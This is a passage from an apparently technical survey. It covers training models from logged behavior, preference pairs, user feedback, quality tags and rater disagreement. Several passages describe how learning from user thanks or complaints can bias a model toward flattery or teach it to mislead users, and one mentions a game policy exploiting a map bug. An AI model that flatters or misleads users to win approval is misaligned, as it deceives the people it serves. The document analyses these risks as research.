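2. Solving for the reward gives $r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z$.
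3. In the Bradley-Terry loss, the term with $Z$ cancels because both records in a pair share the same starting situation. For a preferred action $a_w$ and a rejected action $a_l$, this leaves
$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right)$$

In the team game, both methods ideally produce the same policy. At $\beta = 1$, that policy helps 26 percent of the time, pushes on 23 percent and uses the map bug 51 percent. It wins 71 percent of its matches.

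DPO suits logs because it needs no new trials. However, its loss depends only on the difference between the terms for the preferred and rejected responses, so training can reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Developers often add an ordinary cloning term for the preferred response to prevent this.

### A few ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Its reward network assigns a number to each situation, and a demonstration's reward is the sum of these numbers. To get more training pairs, T-REX cuts random segments from two demonstrations and labels the segment from the higher-ranked one as better. Some labels are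 wrong because a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch, but training on thousands of pairs averages out much of the error.

The ranking lets the learner outperform the best demonstration. If faster runs always rank higher, the network can learn to reward speed, including speeds that no run in the log reached. In one test, the team trained a simulated running robot and saved demonstrations from the early stages of its training. From as few as nine of these, they cut 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments and trained five reward networks. Across their robot and Atari tasks, the final policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. The team used the true rewards to rank the demonstrations, but T-REX also tolerated considerable ranking noise and could learn from the order in which an improving learner produced its attempts. T-REX still needs new trials to train the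 policy.

*Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) instead uses comparisons to filter a log, with no new trials. The study divided robomimic's 300 nut-fitting demonstrations into 150 labeled good, okay or bad and 150 unlabeled. One network turns each segment into a short list of numbers that includes the segment's position in the demonstration, because the same movement can be sensible early on and a sign of trouble later. A second network learns from pairs of segments to give the one with the better label a higher score. The method then ranks the unlabeled demonstrations by how many of their segments score well.

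The harder test used different operators in the two halves. Each method selected 50 of the 150 unlabeled demonstrations to train a behavior-cloned policy with memory.

| Selection method | Good demonstrations among the 50 | Success of the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 20% |
| Comparisons without the added features | 27 | 38% |
| Learning to Discern | 39 | 44% |
| Perfect selection | 50 | 46% |

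When the same operators appeared in both halves, the clone trained on the method's selection and the best labeled demonstrations succeeded 66 percent of the time, the same as with perfect selection, compared with 54 percent for ILEED's selection. These tests compare selections of equal size, so they do not show that filtering beats training on everything. On a real robot stacking cubes, success rose from 50 percent with random selection to 80 percent with the method's selection, but in only 10 trials. Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that dropping whole demonstrations wastes their good segments.

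Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, avoid both the ranking and the separate reward model. They compare the learner's attempts directly with the demonstrations on several costs, such as how far a lunar lander touches down from its pad and how fast it spins. The penalty for cost $k$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha_k (f_k(\text{learner}) - f_k(\text{demonstration})) + 1\big)$$

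where $f_k$ is the cost and $\alpha_k$ sets the required margin. If every penalty is zero, the learner beats the demonstration on all costs, so its attempt is better however the demonstrator weighs them against each other. Someone still has to supply suitable costs or a way of learning them.

### Rankings made by adding noise

D-REX needs no ranking from people. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, make one in four steps.

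1. Clone the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone several times with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions.
3. Mark each run with less noise as better than each run with more.
4. Train a reward network on these pairs as in T-REX, then use reinforcement learning to find a policy.

The method gives a low reward to events that become more common with noise and a high reward to those that become rarer. It assumes that the demonstrators do better than chance and that more noise makes play worse. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it excludes the reversed goal, under which random play would be better than the demonstrations.

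The comparisons can narrow the possible goals quickly. Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $\log_2(1/(1-x))$ random comparisons are enough to rule out a fraction $x$ of the possible weights, so seven would rule out 99 percent. Real comparisons are not random in the way the proof assumes, and many repeat what earlier ones showed. Brown and his colleagues also prove that the learner beats the demonstrator if the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible by more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ plus a term for imperfect training, where $\gamma$ is the discount and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the learned reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with an error of up to 0.01 per step, the guarantee requires a shortfall of more than 2 points.

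In experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX could significantly outperform its demonstrators. But Pan and colleagues warn that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks, and Kuhar and colleagues raise a similar objection. The assumption that noise worsens play fails in the team game, where the clone wins 51 percent of matches and a player who chooses among the three actions at random wins 63 percent, because random play pushes on alone less often. D-REX would still rank the clone's play above random play and learn to reward pushing on, the worst of the three actions.

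### A model that judges the log

A language model can also compare logged events. *Motif* (2023) applies this to NetHack, a dungeon game that describes what happens in short messages. Llama 2 70B is given two messages and picks the one that suggests better progress, and its choices are used to train a reward network. Llama chose a message about finding a staircase over one about solid rock, and chose neither when comparing the rock message with an empty one. The judging model needs to know the game, and FLAN-T5 XXL, a smaller model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. Messages also leave out much of the situation, so the judge cannot tell from them whether a player reached the staircase by a foolish route.

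Web text can help a judge model compare new answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write a question that a web page answers, then sampled several answers from the model they wanted to train. A judge model scored the answers using the page as a reference, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. After DPO on these pairs, a version of Mistral-7B scored 35.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers. It scored 26.6 percent after DPO on pairs made from a standard set of questions without reference pages. The questions also differed between the two runs, but a separate check supports the value of the pages, since the judge's choices matched GPT-4 Turbo's about 8 percentage points more often with them.

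### Choosing a jump pad in Bleeding Edge

Jelley and colleagues trained an agent on their 9,875 hours of Bleeding Edge play and used comparisons to make it run to a chosen one of three launch pads, or "jump pads". They trained it in five stages.

1. Cloning. This produced the clone described earlier, a network with 103 million parameters that reached a pad in 56 percent of attempts. An agent acting at random never did.
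2. Fine-tuning. The team picked 300 successful runs from the log, 100 per pad, and trained further on those. The agent now reached a pad 89 percent of the time and used the three more evenly.
3. Comparisons. The agent made 2,400 new runs, 1,000 of them for training the reward model. A program preferred runs to the chosen pad over runs to another pad, and those over runs that reached none. Within each group it preferred shorter runs.
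4. Preference fine-tuning. A Bradley-Terry reward model scored the training runs, and the agent cloned the top 20 percent. This is a filter with a learned score.
5. Reinforcement learning. The agent made up to 9,600 more runs, about a day of play, and learned from the reward model's scores. In the end it reached the chosen pad, left or right, nearly every time.

The log was useful even though few of its hours involved jump pads. An agent trained only on the 300 selected runs failed about 20 percent of the time, twice as often as the agent that had first cloned the whole log. When it missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind, while the agent that had cloned the log could turn around and try again. The selected runs contained no such recoveries, so that agent probably learned them from the unfiltered play.

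The reward model predicted over 90 percent of preferences correctly after about 100 comparisons, which the team estimates would take a person less than an hour to label. This worked because the reward model used the agent's own internal representation of the game. When it used random image features instead, its accuracy for the right-hand pad fell to around 20 percent as the team added comparisons. The team suspects it had learned to assign higher rewards to short runs from one starting point.

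The results for the right-hand pad also showed how narrow data limited the agent. Half of all runs started on the right side of the island, but only 1 percent of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to that pad started there. Without stage 4, reinforcement learning reached only about 40 percent success in the same time.

A program generated the preferences in this study by applying a simple, consistent rule about where the agent should go. It compared every possible pair of runs, so 100 comparisons involved only about 15 runs. People judging sportsmanship or style would make mistakes and might need far more examples. The pairs came from new runs by the agent, so the study does not show that comparisons of logged play alone would be enough.

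### What users said next

In chat logs, users often react to an answer in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, a log of everyday use of OpenAI's models. They divided reactions into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for missing information. In the 109 conversations they labeled by hand, complaints were common in later turns and praise was rare. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the rest. In fully labeled conversations, it found only 36 percent of the feedback, and 39 percent of what it flagged was not feedback.

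They then fine-tuned two small models in several ways. One method, KTO, makes praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely, and does not need paired answers. In the other tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to clone. The table gives results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. Higher scores are better on both.

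| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

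Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. Using the content of complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unstated wishes may make it follow detailed instructions less closely.

Two methods from 2026 got better results by controlling how much the model learns from each reaction. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) describe UNO, a system that turns complaints into preference pairs. A model extracts rules from the complaint, such as "use less technical language", and rewrites its answer to follow them. The rewritten answer counts as better than the original. UNO then groups similar pairs and measures how far the users' rules differ from those the model would have predicted. A large difference may mean that the feedback contains information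 the model lacks or that it is noise, and the model can't distinguish the two. UNO therefore uses DPO only where the difference is small and a test shows improvement. Otherwise, it trains a critic to suggest revisions to the model's drafts.

UNO beat the untrained model in all eight combinations of four task types and two models, while plain DPO, which trains on all the pairs at once, did worse than the untrained model in five. For phi-4 on tasks with long inputs and short outputs, the score was 46.5 before training, 32.6 after plain DPO and 52.6 after UNO. The users in this benchmark were simulated, though UNO also did best in a smaller test on real conversations.

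Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do not make pairs at all. They show the model the user's next message $o$ in advance and measure how this changes the probability of each token $y_i$ in the original answer to request $x$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that token. Training then uses $A_i$ as the token's advantage. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, "Hey" becomes less likely in hindsight and gets a negative value. If the user asks an unrelated arithmetic question instead, the values stay near zero.

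The team trained the model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard math and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
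| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Random conversations gave only small gains and some small losses, which means much of the benefit depended on how the conversations were selected. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on general requests with the selected data but got slightly worse at math and coding. Cloning the logged answers instead lowered its score on general requests to 18.9. The models, tests and methods all differed from those of Liu and colleagues, so these results don't contradict their findings. The results suggest that a user's reply is more useful for identifying which part of an answer to change than for judging the whole answer.

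### What a complaint or a thank-you means

A complaint shows that the user wanted something different. The answer may have been wrong, but the request may also have been vague, or the user may have changed their mind or disliked a correct answer. In Liu and colleagues' data, refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so they were not a major cause. A correction with checkable details, such as an error message from code, is much better evidence of a mistake than "that's wrong". Silence is even harder to interpret, because users may leave after either a good answer or a bad one.

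Thanks show that users were pleased at the time, often before they had checked whether the answer was true. Thanks can also reward bad conduct. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than others, and that users often praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users praised the model as part of an attempt to get it to do something harmful.

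Learning from such reactions biases a model toward flattery. Suppose users thank a model for 20 percent of flattering reviews of their essays and 10 percent of honest ones. If we pair flattering reviews with honest ones, keep only the pairs in which exactly one review was thanked, and label that review as preferred, the flattering review is preferred in 69 percent of pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to favor flattery, even though most flattering reviews got no thanks. Complaints can have the same effect. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, a method that rewrites the answer to satisfy the complaint will label the false version as better.

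The benchmarks in these experiments mainly measure helpfulness and knowledge, so they could miss such a change. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that their method adapts quickly to individual users. After 200 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers suited that user better than the original model's more than 95 percent of the time. The same process could teach a model to mislead a user who rewards it for misleading them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless wishes from harmful ones, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that shows the model the user's reply.

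## Direct comparisons of the methods

Most of the results so far come from papers that tested one use of a score against plain cloning. Each used its own data and scores, so if conditioning gains ten points in one paper and filtering gains five in another, we can't tell which is better. Three studies compared several uses on the same scored data. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to keep small language models from producing unwanted text. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, tried to improve larger language models at math, programming and general knowledge. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, trained robot models on human demonstrations of uneven quality. None of the three trained a model on pairs of better and worse records.

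### Keeping unwanted text out of a model's output

Korbak and colleagues trained each model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the study compared more uses of a score than either of the later ones. It had three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

- Toxicity: a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was offensive.
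- Personal information: a program counted names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character.
- Code style: a checker counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for the programming language Python, per character.

They compared plain training with five ways to use these scores:

- Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest until the model had seen 3.32 billion tokens.
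- Conditioning put a "good" or "bad" marker before nearly every sentence or line of code. When the model wrote text, it started from the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training cloned the good sentences and made the tokens of the bad ones less likely.
- Reward-weighted regression gave each sentence an exponential weight based on its score.
- Advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting a predicted score.

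The plain model's output had an average toxicity of 0.0141, and conditioning lowered this to 0.0011. Conditioning also gave the best score on personal information. Filtering scored best on code style and second on the other two tasks.

To measure lost ability, the team checked how far each model's predictions were from those of a much larger model, GPT-3 or its programming version. By this measure, filtering reduced ability more than any other method on personal information and code style, while conditioning offered the best overall balance. But on a test of writing working programs, with 100 tries per problem, only filtering matched plain training, and conditioning did no better than the two weighted methods. The distance from GPT-3 also grows when a model writes in a different style, so it may overstate how much ability filtering lost on code.

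The team also trained the text models further on eight language-understanding tasks. The table gives average scores. A network with no earlier training scored 53.4.

| Method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditioning | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

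Weighting did poorly. Both versions reduced unwanted text only slightly, and both moved the models' predictions well away from GPT-3's. However, the weights penalized bad text only mildly. The toxicity score ran from −1 to 0 and the temperature was 1, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still counted 37 percent ($e^{-1}$) as much as a harmless one. On personal information, a 100-character sentence containing two names scored −0.02. At the temperature of 10 used for reward weighting, its weight was 0.998, compared with 1 for a clean sentence. Korbak and colleagues chose these temperatures after trying several settings, so stronger weights may have had other drawbacks. Still, the results are weak evidence against weighting in general.

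Fewer updates may also explain the low scores of the two weighted toxicity models. They processed 1,024 pieces of text before each update, while the others processed 64, so with the same number of tokens they received a sixteenth as many updates. On personal information, where all the models used 64, the advantage-weighted model matched plain training.

The team also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad output. After ten rounds, conditioning and filtering were the most robust overall. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. The attacks were still getting more effective against every method when the search ended.

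Conditioning lowered the personal-information score more when it started earlier. The score fell to 0.0013 with conditioning throughout training, to 0.0018 when conditioning started halfway through, and to 0.0023 when it started with about a tenth of the training left.

Two features of the design limit the comparison. The team used the same scorers for training and testing, so an insult that the classifier missed in training would also count as clean in testing. They also filtered whole documents but tagged single sentences for conditioning. A long document with one insult could pass the filter, and the model would then learn the insult as ordinary text. Conditioning would tag the insult as bad. Some of conditioning's advantage on toxicity may therefore come from scoring sentences instead of whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that conditioning worked much better with tags on sentences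 or lines than with one tag per document.

### Tagging text to improve a model's abilities

Cui and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rate documents from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then give each an overall rating and a short critique. Their method, Introspective Training, turns the overall rating into a tag from "low" to "high" and puts it in front of the document. Another version uses the critique instead.

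The main test used a model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch on about 106 billion tokens. Only two collections of math and code, about 22 percent of the training text, had tags.

| Test | Plain training | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
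| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| Reading (RACE) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

In further tests on math and code data, tagged models needed up to 2.8 times less computation to reach the same score. This figure includes the judge's computation, counted as two operations per parameter for each input or output token, compared with six for each training token.

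The gain depends on which tag the user puts in the prompt. The next table covers models that trained on 95 billion tokens and then continued training on a mixed collection, on math, or on code.

| Training and tag in the prompt | Mixed data, average of eight tests | Math data, MATH | Code data, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no tag | 46.8 | 38.9 | 35.6 |
| Tagged training, no tag | 46.8 | 35.2 | 37.5 |
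| Tagged training, "low" | 46.6 | 34.4 | 38.5 |
| Tagged training, "medium-low" | 50.4 | 43.5 | 44.8 |
| Tagged training, "medium" | 52.2 | 45.1 | 42.0 |
| Tagged training, "medium-high" | 53.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 |
| Tagged training, "high" | 51.7 | 48.5 | 36.0 |

Without a tag in the prompt, the tagged model was no better on the mixed data than the plain one. The highest tag was never the best choice in these three columns, and on code it was hardly better than plain training. Only about 3.5 percent of the code had the top rating, and Cui and colleagues think this code was narrow and template-like. On the other programming test, MBPP, models asked for "high" wrote longer programs and more often tried to load libraries that the test did not provide. The judge's criteria were written for general text and did not include whether a program worked.

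A user therefore has to find the best tag by trial. The team chose tags by their scores on the same tests it reports. It chose the plain model's tag the same way, which makes the comparison fairer. Still, picking the best of several results helps most when a model's scores depend heavily on the tag. A version with critiques raised the average on mixed data from 53.1 to 55.7, after a search through 50 possible critiques.

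Tags had smaller or less clear benefits in later stages of training. A model with 12 billion parameters that had already been trained on 12 trillion tokens scored 65.8 on HumanEval after further training on tagged code and 55.2 after further training on untagged code. For a version trained on 18 trillion tokens, further training on the math data lowered the MATH score from 77.6 to 66.1 without tags and to 69.6 with them. When the team fine-tuned on three sets of selected conversations, tags added between 0.8 and 1.7 points, probably because the selection had already removed most of the differences in quality.

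### Tags and filters as computation grows

Cui and colleagues also tested whether they could get the same benefit by dropping the lower-rated documents. They continued training on math documents with only the top rating, the top two ratings or the top three, and went through each set up to eight times. The larger sets gave better results, and their advantage grew with more computation. With the top rating alone, scores on both math tests began to fall after about $10^{21}$ operations, while scores with the other two sets were still improving.

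For a model of this size, $10^{21}$ operations are enough to train on about 22 billion tokens. The whole math collection has only about 6 billion, so the model had gone through the top-rated part several times by then. Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting.

All the filtered sets in this test kept their tags, so the test did not compare tagging with ordinary filtering. It does show that lower-rated documents are worth keeping if they have tags. The largest set left out documents with the two lowest ratings, so the test cannot show whether the worst documents help or hurt.

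### Robot demonstrations

Yan and colleagues released AXIS-Bench, a test built on 5,000 crowdsourced demonstrations in which people steered a simulated robot arm. The recordings total about 35 hours and contain natural hesitations and detours. The team trained three existing robot models (π0.5, SmolVLA and X-VLA) on these recordings. They then fine-tuned each model on 354 demonstrations of 24 other tasks and ran it 1,200 times.

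The simulator records where every object is, so the team could score progress directly, which they did in two ways. The first score combines the object's progress toward its goal with the gripper's distance from the object. The second, which they call approach-aware, measures the approach and the handling of the object separately. They computed each score for short chunks and for whole episodes. A chunk score is the progress over ten video frames, or about two thirds of a second. An episode score is the share of moments in a demonstration that are followed by progress.

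They used the scores in three ways:

- Weighting multiplied each chunk's loss by $\min(e^{10\Delta}, 2)$, where $\Delta$ is its progress. Episode weights had a similar spread.
- Filtering kept the better half of the data and repeated it to match the number of updates in plain cloning.
- Conditioning added a quality tag from 1 to 5 to the instruction. Every fine-tuning demonstration had the tag 5, and so did the instructions in the test.

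Three models, two scores, two granularities and three uses make 36 combinations. The team singled out only one recipe, conditioning on approach-aware episode scores, for improving the average success of all three models.

| Result | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with fine-tuning only | 8.83% | 2.50% | 6.17% |
| Success with plain cloning first | 57.42% | 5.08% | 25.75% |
| Success with conditioning first | 58.00% | 8.83% | 27.83% |
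| Relative gain over plain cloning | 1.02% | 73.77% | 8.09% |
| Relative gain, mean and standard deviation of three training runs | 3.86 ± 5.83% | 23.42 ± 45.42% | 5.62 ± 5.39% |

SmolVLA's 74 percent gain amounts to 45 more successes in 1,200 attempts, and π0.5's gain amounts to seven more. The last row shows how much the results depended on the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Conditioning beat plain cloning in six of the nine pairs of runs, tied in one and lost in two.

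The ranking of the methods also changed with the model. Conditioning was best for SmolVLA. For π0.5, conditioning and weighting did about equally well and filtering did worse. For X-VLA, filtering beat conditioning with both scores and at both granularities. Weighting by approach-aware chunk scores improved on plain cloning for all three models, but only by 0.67 points for π0.5 and 0.50 for SmolVLA. Weighting did better here than it did on language models.

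Some of the gain from conditioning may come from the constant tag in fine-tuning, which contains no information about quality. When Yan and colleagues added that tag to models that had gone through plain cloning, success changed by −0.33 points for π0.5, +0.83 for SmolVLA and +1.75 for X-VLA. Compared with these tagged models, conditioning gained about 0.9 points for π0.5, 2.9 for SmolVLA and 0.3 for X-VLA, down from 2.1 for X-VLA in the original comparison.

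When a model had already trained with quality tags, keeping the tag in fine-tuning helped in 15 of 18 comparisons across training runs. The effect of using the tag at test time was less predictable. After tagged fine-tuning, X-VLA did better without the tag in all three runs.

A further experiment tested the methods on a real robot arm, with ten tasks and 240 attempts per method. The team trained π0.5 on 19,250 simulated demonstrations and then on 25 real ones for each task. The success rate was 9.6 percent with the real demonstrations alone, 31.7 percent with plain cloning of the simulated data first, and 32.5 percent with conditioning on quality tags. Conditioning had only two more successes than plain cloning, and did better on five tasks and worse on four. The experiment therefore shows a clear benefit from the simulated demonstrations but no clear evidence of a benefit from their quality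 tags.

### Agreement with people and usefulness for training

Yan and colleagues asked three people to mark unproductive stretches in 50 demonstrations. The simpler score, which does not separate the approach from the handling, correlated with these judgments at 0.61, compared with 0.53 for the approach-aware score. This difference is uncertain with so few demonstrations, but one might still expect the simpler score to be the better filter.

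The team compared each filter with a random choice of half the data. Selecting chunks by the simpler score beat random selection by 3.17 points for SmolVLA but was 3.00 points worse for X-VLA. Selecting chunks by the approach-aware score beat random selection by 3.08 points for SmolVLA and 2.58 for X-VLA. Selecting whole episodes by the approach-aware score also beat random selection, by 1.08 points for SmolVLA and 5.75 for X-VLA.

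People rated demonstrations by how much of each was wasted, which is a reasonable measure of quality. But a robot model may also need examples of careful positioning before a grasp, when the object has not yet moved. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that both scores may undervalue preparation and recovery from mistakes. Even when a score correlates highly with human ratings, researchers still need to train a model on the selected data and test it.

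### Data size, granularity and aim

The studies suggest that filtering hurts performance when it leaves so little data that the model has to repeat it many times. This happened with the top-rated math documents and with the StarCraft II models trained on only the best players. Yan and colleagues used a much milder filter, which kept the better half of the demonstrations. Judging by the number of updates, filtering went through that half about twice, while plain cloning went through the full set about once. Under those conditions, filtering could beat conditioning.

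However, more data does not always favor conditioning. Conditioned π0.5 models did worse than plain clones with 1,000 or 2,500 demonstrations and slightly better with 5,000. SmolVLA gained from conditioning at all three sizes, and X-VLA gained at 1,000 and 5,000 but not at 2,500. Training also lasted longer on the larger sets, so these results do not separate the effect of data size from that of longer training.

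An older comparison on simulated walking and running robots shows that keeping all the data is not enough by itself to beat filtering. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a clone of the best 10 percent of trajectories averaged 74.0, while plain return conditioning averaged 64.6. Weighting the training data and adding a conservative training term raised the conditioned model's average to 76.5. This combined method led filtering by the most on the lowest-quality data, where it scored 67.0 to filtering's 59.7. The filtering scores came from another paper, so small gaps may reflect differences in setup.

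The best granularity for quality labels differed between text and robots. In text, Korbak and colleagues got better results from tagging sentences than from tagging documents. In robotics, Yan and colleagues found that conditioning worked better with episode scores than with chunk scores in five of six settings, while filtering usually worked better with chunk scores. Averaged across training runs, both patterns held for SmolVLA and X-VLA but reversed for π0.5.

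One likely reason is that a reader can usually tell from a single sentence whether it is insulting, but it is hard to judge how well a robot is doing its task from two thirds of a second of movement. Chunk tags also create a problem when the model is used. Always requesting the top tag means requesting rapid progress at every moment, which few demonstrations show from beginning to end. Filtering doesn't impose this requirement, and it can keep the productive parts of a poor demonstration and drop the rest. These explanations fit the results, but none of the studies tested them directly.

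The best method also depends on the aim. Conditioning did best where the goal was to avoid a kind of output without losing much ability, and tags on math and code made models more capable when the user asked for a suitable tag. Neither result shows that a conditioned model is safe if the user can choose the tag. Filtering has better evidence for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether, as described earlier. The robot study measured only task success, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods teaches considerate or safe conduct.

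### The missing comparison with preference pairs

No published study appears to compare filtering, weighting, conditioning and preference relabeling on the same log. Cui and colleagues came close to preference relabeling in one experiment. Their judge compared documents in pairs, with seven comparisons for each document, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into scores. Pairwise judging raised the average after fine-tuning from 45.4 to 46.1, but they converted the scores back into tags, so the model never trained on pairs.

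The closest comparison is in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which tested several methods on the same collection of preferred and rejected answers, using seven language models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. One method was conditioning, with each answer tagged as preferred or rejected. Another was DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A third was an offline version of PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward of 1 for preferred answers and −1 for rejected ones. This resembles weighting, except that it also trains the model to avoid rejected answers.

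With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO and the offline version of PPO matched or beat conditioning at every model size, but the differences were statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods was much better than cloning the preferred answers, which is a form of filtering. Offline PPO did as well as DPO on all but the largest model, so the benefit for larger models did not always depend on comparing answers directly. The data consisted of ready-made comparisons, but with an ordinary behavior log, someone would first have to create the pairs.

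*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering with learning from preference pairs during pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. A judge scored several continuations of a text, which could include the original, a rewritten version and the model's own attempts. Cloning the best one raised a safety score from 76.9 to 85.0. Using DPO on the best and worst raised it to 91.1, but with 16 attempts by the model for each text. With a single attempt and a rewritten version, DPO still improved writing quality, while cloning the best candidate did not significantly change it. Much of the training signal came from the model's own attempts, so the study does not show how much a model could learn from pairs drawn from a log alone.

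*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) builds its DPO pairs from logged episodes, matching the action at a given step of a higher-return episode with the action at the same step of a lower-return one. It compares DPO with cloning and two kinds of offline reinforcement learning, but doesn't include filtering or conditioning. In the derivation of DPO, the term $Z$ cancels because both actions in a pair start from the same situation. After a few steps, two episodes have usually reached different situations, so their pairs don't meet this condition, and the action treated as better may only look better because its situation was easier.

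## How far judgments of quality disagree

Every quality score depends on someone's judgment, even when a classifier produces it. Two people may judge the same record differently because one was careless, because they know different facts about it, or because they have different standards. Collecting more ratings helps only when the cause is carelessness.

### Telling the sources apart

Careless raters tend to contradict themselves when they judge the same thing again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such contradictions in two collections of ratings. In PRISM, a set of scores for chatbot answers, one person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. For the other collection, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system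 from 0 to 100. Three pairs of these requests differed only in wording. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by at most 15 points in 71 percent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 percent. One rater gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Carelessness does not explain all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues found contradictions even among people who had passed attention checks. They argue that many raters have no settled opinion and make one up when asked, which looks the same as carelessness in the data.

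A repeat test can't detect missing context. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer the same way each time and still disagree with someone who takes it to mean "comforting". A better test is to supply the missing information and see whether agreement rises. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) found that raters of toxic language agreed more when they had explicit criteria. However, ratings made with the criteria agreed with ratings made without them even less than the ratings made without them agreed with each other. The criteria probably replaced the raters' own standards with a new one, rather than just clearing up a misunderstanding.

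Different values are the likeliest explanation when people repeat their answers, know the same facts and still disagree. It is stronger evidence if their answers also follow their group membership or their other opinions. A useful check is whether the same people agree on factual questions. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, to judge web texts. They measured agreement with kappa,

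$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.58 for whether a person had written the text, 0.75 for whether it showed features of the dialect and 0.62 for whether the writer was a native speaker. It was only 0.19 for whether a language model should produce such text, and −0.02 for whether the text reinforced stereotypes.

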